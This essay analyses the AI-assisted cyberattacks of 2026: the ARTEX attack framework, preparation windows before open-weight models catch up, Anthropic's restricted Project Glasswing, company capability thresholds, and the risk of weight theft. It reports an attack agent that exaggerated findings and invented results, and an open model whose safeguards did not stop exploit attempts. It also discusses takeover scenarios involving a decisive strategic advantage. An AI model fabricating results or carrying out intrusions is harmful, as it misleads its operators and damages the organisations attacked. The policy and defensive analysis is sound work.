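Attackers had shown that AI could run most of an attack well before April. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. The software around the agent was unsophisticated and mostly open source. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so human operators had to check its work.

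ARTEX is scaffolding that let people run this kind of operation without being able to build the software themselves. The timing fits this explanation. The engineer published ARTEX in late July, the FBI says attackers had begun using it by August, the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, and intrusions with ARTEX surged in October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said such attacks had been "theoretically possible before" but attackers were now carrying them out at scale.

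A low price also lets an attacker try more targets. In the ConnectWise campaign, the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of the service's customer accounts. Even if each attempt had only an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 90%.

The evidence is weaker on whether ARTEX helps beginners. The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex break-ins. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of the traces attackers leave when they use AI, found that novices could produce malicious tools but had limited success, while skilled attackers achieved far more. Both accounts could be true if ARTEX supplies the planning that novices lack, but the groups Microsoft has named are mostly experienced spies. If groups like these gain the most, the main effect of cheap AI so far may be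 that already capable people attack more targets.

The timing does not rule out the frontier jump as a cause, because leading models were improving over the same months. An AI company or a government institute could separate the framework's effect from the models' by running ARTEX against the same simulated network with models from 2025 and with models from after April. If the older models did nearly as well, the framework would be enough to explain the change. If they failed, the improvement in the models would also matter.

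### The case for more reporting

Governments and companies have also become more willing to disclose attacks and describe them as AI-assisted. Norway published its first assessment of its national cyber risk. Once Microsoft and other companies had published the traces ARTEX leaves, investigators could recognise it in cases they might earlier have recorded as ordinary break-ins.

The number of serious attacks was also high before any of this. The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record online attacks* reports that the NCSC dealt with a record number of nationally significant incidents in 2024–25, and that its "highly significant" category grew by 50%. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that in the twelve months to 31 August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support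 in 337, of which 80 were nationally significant. That is almost seven a month in Britain alone, so several countries could suffer prominent attacks within a few weeks of each other without any change in the underlying rate.

The NCSC's reporting year ended just before the rise it has described since September, so its annual count can serve only as a baseline for the autumn. Comparable figures for the following months would help measure the rise, particularly if the agency kept its definitions unchanged.

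More reporting does not explain all of the evidence. Microsoft's logs recorded the failed sign-ins whether or not anyone announced them, and the NCSC says some of the recent incidents caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold in a system. A change in how people label attacks could exaggerate AI's role, but it could not have caused those intrusions.

### What could establish the cause

The field evidence shows that people are using AI in attacks that do harm. The harm includes the theft of data on 67,000 South Koreans and an outage at a government department, but it is far smaller than the catastrophes that Sotala and Bostrom had in mind. European and British officials reported lost services and possible exposure of data, and the British department continued to pay benefits throughout.

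The spread of cheap tools explains the autumn's known ARTEX campaigns better than the jump in frontier capabilities does, because the weaknesses investigators have described were old and the models they found on attackers' machines were mostly low-cost. That judgement could change quickly, since it depends heavily on an FBI advisory about the machines investigators happened to examine, and the government breaches remain unattributed.

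Records of which model the attackers used would help most. Companies that sell access to models hold some of these records, and attackers sometimes leave others exposed. Censys found 32 publicly accessible directories on ARTEX servers, some containing attack tools and other sensitive files. When attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, seized or exposed machines may be the only source of such records.

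Even a complete list of the models attackers used would not show what would have happened without the jump, because some attackers who used a new model could have succeeded with an old one. A monthly count of successful attacks that depended on previously unknown flaws would be more informative than a count of all AI-assisted attacks, since the April jump was clearest in building exploits. That count would need a baseline from before April, because well-funded attackers were finding and using unknown flaws long before AI could help them.

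## How a jump in one domain changes strategy compared with a general takeoff

Governments and companies had to respond to the hacking advances of 2026 before anyone knew how much those advances had contributed to that autumn's attacks. Their problem was still narrower than a general takeoff would be. A jump in one ability leaves the rest of the world working much as it did before, so responders can concentrate on one kind of harm.

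The table compares the two cases. The middle column draws mostly on hacking, where the evidence of a jump is strongest. Nobody has observed a fast general takeoff, so the right-hand column is theoretical.

| | Jump in one domain | Fast general takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Specific, if someone runs the right tests | Visible in most tests, but with little time to act |
| Who gains first | The developer and those it gives access to | The developer, or the AI system itself, in every field |
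| How long the lead lasts | In hacking, weeks over the nearest rival and 4 to 7 months over open models | Unknown, and it may grow if AI speeds up AI research |
| Whether defenders get the same tool | Yes in hacking, if the developer shares it; only partly in biology | Yes, but the tool may itself be the danger |
| Remedies that fit | Restricted access, patching, screening | A pause, and control over the AI systems themselves |
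| Whether people can reverse the outcome | They can repair flaws but cannot recall open models | Possibly not, if someone gains a decisive strategic advantage |

### Where the two cases differ

People can act on a warning about one domain because they know what to prepare for. When AISI reported that hacking scores had risen above their trend, a bank's security team could decide which of its systems to check first. In a fast general takeoff, nearly every score would rise at once, so governments would have less time and would have to guess which danger would come first.

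A company that leads only in hacking may be able to break into many systems, which could amount to Sotala's major strategic advantage. But it would still depend on people for money, materials and planning, so it probably wouldn't gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to work where people still add something, such as work requiring niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and the use of insiders. In a general takeoff, AI would get better at that work too.

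In 2026, the leading AI company had a short lead over its nearest rival. Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Anthropic's model within the same month. In a general takeoff the lead could grow, because better AI might speed up AI research. For example, if a company is six months ahead and its AI doubles its research speed while its rival's speed stays the same, its lead will grow to twelve months of ordinary progress after half a year.

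Defenders can use a hacking model too, if its developer lets them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said that the British government was already finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

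Defenders gain less from the same tool in biology, because people still have to manufacture and distribute any vaccine that AI helps to design. Screening DNA orders works better there because it blocks a step that many attackers need. A software update can also restore most of the screening's effectiveness, as it did after Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could disguise harmful proteins from it.

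A pause in training fits a general takeoff better than a local jump. If hacking skill comes largely from general improvements in programming and autonomy, as AISI suspects, a company cannot stop hacking skill from growing without also stopping progress in many other areas. Governments would be asking companies to give up progress in medicine and software to solve a problem in one field. A pause during a general takeoff would give up just as much progress, but it would address the whole problem.

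People can reverse some of the effects of a local jump. Maintainers can repair a flaw, and a company can cut off a customer who abuses its model. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once users have copied it to private computers, where they can also remove its safeguards. A contagious pathogen would be at least as hard to recall. In a general takeoff, whoever gained a decisive strategic advantage could also stop everyone else from correcting the result.

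### The preparation window

A developer that restricts a capable model gives defenders time to prepare, but only until a similar model is available without restrictions. This *preparation window* starts when the capability first appears in a restricted model, and its length depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with the closed model that did about as well, then counted the months between their releases. The tests were 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It therefore lagged by four to seven months, compared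 with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure is better supported than the upper one, because AISI had many short tasks and only a few networks. An open model can also get stuck on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

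These figures are close to the general gap between open and closed models, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts at four to eight months, citing outside data. Hacking ability seems to have spread to open models at about the same pace as other capabilities.

A simple example shows what a jump does to the window. Suppose the trend predicts that a restricted model will have some ability in seven months, and that open models will follow five months later. Security teams therefore plan for twelve months. Then a restricted model with the ability appears today:

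planned time = 7 months until the trend reaches the ability + 5 months of lag = 12 months

actual time = 12 months − 7 months of jump = 5 months

An organisation that needs all twelve months, like the hospital network described earlier, would be less than halfway through its preparations when attackers could download a model with the ability. This assumes that open models still follow five months behind, that defenders learn of the ability on the first day, and that attackers have no other way to get it.

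The assumption about open models matters most. AISI says its measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models stayed on their old trend, they would reach the ability in month twelve, as expected, and the defenders would lose no time. If they reproduced half of the jump, the defenders would have eight and a half months. The example's five months is the bad case, in which open models reproduce the whole jump.

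Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gives a partial test. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, a hundred days after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had in February, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

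Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, so within about three months an open model could sometimes do what had been new in April. But it lagged badly at building exploits, where the April jump had been clearest. On ExploitBench, the best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail 41 independent tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so Kimi K3's true rate was probably lower.

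Defenders therefore had little time to prepare for simple attacks on weak networks and more time to prepare for new exploits. A single figure for the lag can hide this difference. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, TechInformed reports, so they can't be withdrawn. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests.

Prices also fall when the window ends. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. This price gap overstates the savings, because DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier, which had not been among the best models at hacking in its time. On short tasks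 that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

Britain's NCSC has applied the same reasoning to the models that solved Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, cited a lag of four to six months and expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. A lag of that length would end between January and March 2027 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, and between March and May for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. Haigh's forecast sensibly allows for a longer lag, since AISI measured the lag on models from before the spring's jump.

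The other two assumptions are also doubtful. Some attackers don't wait for open models and instead use commercial ones through illegal resellers. Expert Insights reports that Google had already disrupted a campaign that used the first AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Defenders may learn of an ability late, because the developer has the model first and decides when to announce it.

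### Project Glasswing

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use the preparation window. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to search for flaws in their own products and in widely used software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

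According to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026), the project grew quickly from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, and new partners have to meet Anthropic's security criteria. By the time of the expansion, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. To repair 10,000 flaws in five months, maintainers would have to fix about 67 a day, and users would still have to install the repairs.

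Finding flaws seems to have been much faster than fixing them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws in the company's status report had been patched. He also thinks Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws, and he objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. The lack of patches is a serious problem even if he is wrong about the model, because the partners must now guard a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws in common software that would be valuable to an attacker.

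A low repair rate after a few weeks is not strange in itself. According to Anthropic, the industry convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. But a five-month window is about 150 days, so a flaw found after day 60 could still be unpublished when open models catch up. Customers who don't know about a flaw have no special reason to hurry to install the update that fixes it.

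The convention dates from a time when few people could find the same flaw independently. If many can, a long wait protects users less, because an attacker may find the flaw in the meantime. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised repairing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Most organisations take much longer than that, and a hasty patch can cause an outage.

The most common objection to restricted access is that it gives power to a few firms and states. Goldstein calls Glasswing responsible and necessary, but expects it to reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable systems at first and to protect American interests before others. He also complains that the companies involved operate beyond the authority of governments. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop a partner from warning others about an urgent risk, according to Quartz (2026).

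The numbers support Goldstein's point about reach. Glasswing had about 200 partners worldwide, whereas the NCSC's early-warning service told 8,500 organisations in one year that attackers might have compromised them, ITPro reports. But a partner such as Microsoft or Apple protects everyone who installs its updates, so the number of partners understates the benefit. It is a better guide to who is left out, such as a water company that runs twenty-year-old software from a supplier that no longer exists.

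Governments turned out to have more authority than Goldstein suggested. Anthropic later announced that the United States had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its next models. This is a concern for defenders in Europe and Asia, because their access to the best defensive tools can depend on a decision in Washington.

Organisations with access might also gain a permanent advantage, even though open models eventually catch up with each restricted model. If open models trail by five months and companies restrict every new model, an organisation without access is always five months behind. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and it predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not.

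Wider access would reduce this divide but make unauthorized access more likely. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker use its account during the window, the chance of at least one such breach is about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. However, an attacker with a stolen account does not have the model itself, so the developer can close the account once it notices. This makes restricted access through a company's own servers much easier to correct than an open release.

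RUSI doubts that restricting one company's model can contain the ability. It notes that OpenAI had already introduced a hacking-oriented model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress on its own system for finding flaws. RUSI therefore sees Mythos as one example of a type of capability that is likely to spread. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction for long, but restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders need only a few months.

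### Company thresholds and skipped levels

Several AI companies have written policies that list dangerous abilities by domain and set a level at which the company will add safeguards. In principle, these policies suit a jump in one domain well, because a company can restrict a model that has become too good at hacking without first deciding whether a general takeoff has begun.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has a High and a Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

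On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert judgement and tests from the previous few days. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights, and began monitoring it for risky actions during training and testing. In September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

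The public evidence that Astra met the definition was mixed. Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI's later Zero Energy results are closer to the second route, but the models started from a favourable position. OpenAI applied a weaker standard, acting because it could not rule out the ability. That is the more cautious choice when a false reassurance would do serious harm.

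The company then released Astra in stages, beginning with selected customers. It applied a similar policy to GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for customers who want wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Vetting lets many more defenders use the ability than Glasswing did, but it relies on the company to judge who is a defender.

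Biology shows how these policies work when progress is gradual. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described the safeguards it was adding and expanded its tests. It had time to prepare before a model reached that level. With Astra, the company was tightening its controls while already using the model internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only the month before, had been at High.

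A jump could also take a model past an entire level between two rounds of testing. A company can guard against this by starting to prepare earlier, and the margin it needs is simple to estimate:

margin = time needed to build the safeguards + largest jump the company wants to survive

If the safeguards take four months to build and the company wants to be ready for a seven-month jump, it should start when the trend is still eleven months from the threshold. If it starts only four months before and the jump occurs the next day, the model will pass the threshold before the safeguards are built. The drawback of starting earlier is that, without a jump, the safeguards will be ready seven months before they are needed.

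The margin helps only if the tests can measure how far a model is from a threshold. Zero Energy did this poorly, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed it completely and the next model succeeded completely. A company that relied on one such pass-or-fail test would get no warning before a model crossed its threshold, whereas a test with partial credit would give some.

Some thresholds aren't successive levels on a single scale. Anthropic, for example, has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help that would let people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help that would let expert-backed teams make new weapons whose effects could be far worse than those of past catastrophes.

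A tool that designs new proteins or genomes could matter for CB-2 while doing little for an amateur, who would not know what to do with its output. Active Site's laboratory trial of novices provides evidence about the people CB-1 covers but almost none about experts. A company that tested for CB-2 only after a model had passed CB-1 could miss a jump in what the model can do for experts, so each threshold needs its own tests from the beginning.

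A company's thresholds also bind only that company. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of each other, and open models followed within months. If one developer pauses at a threshold for two months, defenders gain at most two months against attackers who depend on that developer's model, and no time against attackers who can use a rival's.

### Restriction or resilience

Many security officials think the better answer to a jump in AI hacking ability is to make systems harder for anyone to break into. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that AI has exposed gaps that organisations had left open for years. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the agency's data began through software exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. An organisation that removes an unnecessary internet connection is safer against human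 criminals, ARTEX and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Haigh's recommendations after Zero Energy follow this approach. He advised organisations to know what they have connected to the internet and who owns it, use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, and take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. Until they do, he said, they should assume someone may already have broken in. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the tools and standards already exist, and that "the urgency" of using them is new.

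Resilience has clear advantages over restriction. It does not depend on one company's decisions or concentrate power, and it still works after an open model appears. It also helps even if the estimate of the jump was wrong. Basic security would probably have stopped more of the autumn's ARTEX attacks than a tighter limit on Mythos Preview.

But critical infrastructure is slow to make resilient. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Goldstein quotes, points out that operators have often not updated power plants and water systems for years, because the parts must work together and one change can cause a chain of failures. These operators cannot follow the advice to patch within hours. If replacing their equipment takes twelve months and the preparation window is five, they will be exposed for seven months even if they start immediately.

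For these operators, restriction and resilience are complements. Keeping a capability off the open market gives operators time to prepare their systems, but the delay is of little use if they don't. A government could estimate the value of a longer restriction from the number of essential systems that would be ready by the end of it. If hardly any would be, a few extra months would mainly preserve the advantage of those who already have access.

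Human bodies can't be patched like software, so resilience to biological threats means ventilation, stocks of protective equipment, outbreak monitoring and faster vaccine production, most of which take years to build. The case for restricting a model that gives real help with a pathogen is stronger than the case for restricting a hacking model, because a five-month window would close before most of that work had begun.

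### Whether jumps are useful warnings

A visible jump in one domain can prompt people to prepare for dangers they had ignored. After April, the NCSC published new guidance and companies began to search their own software in earnest. Anthropic says it learned a great deal from Glasswing about responding when a model crosses an important threshold, and it expects to face the same problem in other domains. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

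A jump in hacking also affected the politics of AI in general. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, saw AISI's Zero Energy results before publication. TRT Haber reports that on 30 November, the day before they came out, he said it was time to draw a clear line so that people would keep control of AI. He was responding to a test on one simulated network, but his statement was about much more than hacking. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier probably influenced him as well.

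People who see jumps as useful warnings have a good point about severity. Hacking has so far caused far less harm than a biological attack could, so it is a less dangerous domain in which to discover that forecasts are unreliable and defenders are slow. A general takeoff might not give people this chance to learn beforehand.

The weakness of this view is that people may learn the wrong lesson, as the mismatch between the spring's repairs and the autumn's attacks suggests. A government that copied Glasswing to prepare for the next jump would be using a method suited to software, where the owner of a flaw can usually repair it. The warning also depended partly on Anthropic's choice to give it. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview without drawing attention to its hacking ability, or used it privately, and outsiders might have taken months to notice.

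### Whether a local jump stays local

The analysis above assumes that a jump in hacking ability would not affect the rest of AI. But a jump in one domain could also speed up progress in all the others, and measures designed for a local jump would then be inadequate.

A jump in hacking could spread to general capabilities through AI research. The skills that make a model good at building exploits, such as writing code, testing ideas and repairing its own tools, are also useful to AI researchers. If a model used them to improve its successor, the hacking jump would be an early sign of a general acceleration. General scores show little sign of this so far. Five months after Mythos Preview appeared, GPT-6 Astra was less than two months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's general index. But five months may be too short for faster research to affect a released model, so this result is evidence only against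 very fast spillover.

Hacking ability may be mostly a by-product of general AI progress rather than a cause of it. If so, a policy that limits only hacking would not slow that progress, and other abilities that depend on the same skills would still develop.

The second route is theft. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Better hacking tools make this theft easier, and the best target for a thief who has them is a company with an even better model. OpenAI's extra protection for Astra's weights suggests that it takes this risk seriously. Goldstein cites the 512,000 lines that Anthropic accidentally published in March as evidence that containment will fail, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because the lines were code, not the model itself.

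If a government whose own models trail the best by four to eight months stole the best model, it would gain that much progress in every domain at once, including biology, persuasion and AI research, not just in the ability that made the theft possible. This would be a general jump for that government but not for the world, because it would only catch up with the frontier. The leading company would then have a closer competitor and a stronger reason to hurry.

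Even a modest risk of theft has a large effect on the preparation window. If a restricted model's weights have an independent 2% chance of being stolen each month, there is a 90% chance that they will not be stolen within five months. At 10% a month, that falls to 59%. Defenders know the date when a developer publishes its weights, but a thief has every reason to keep quiet, so a bank or a hospital could still be working to a five-month schedule after the window had closed.
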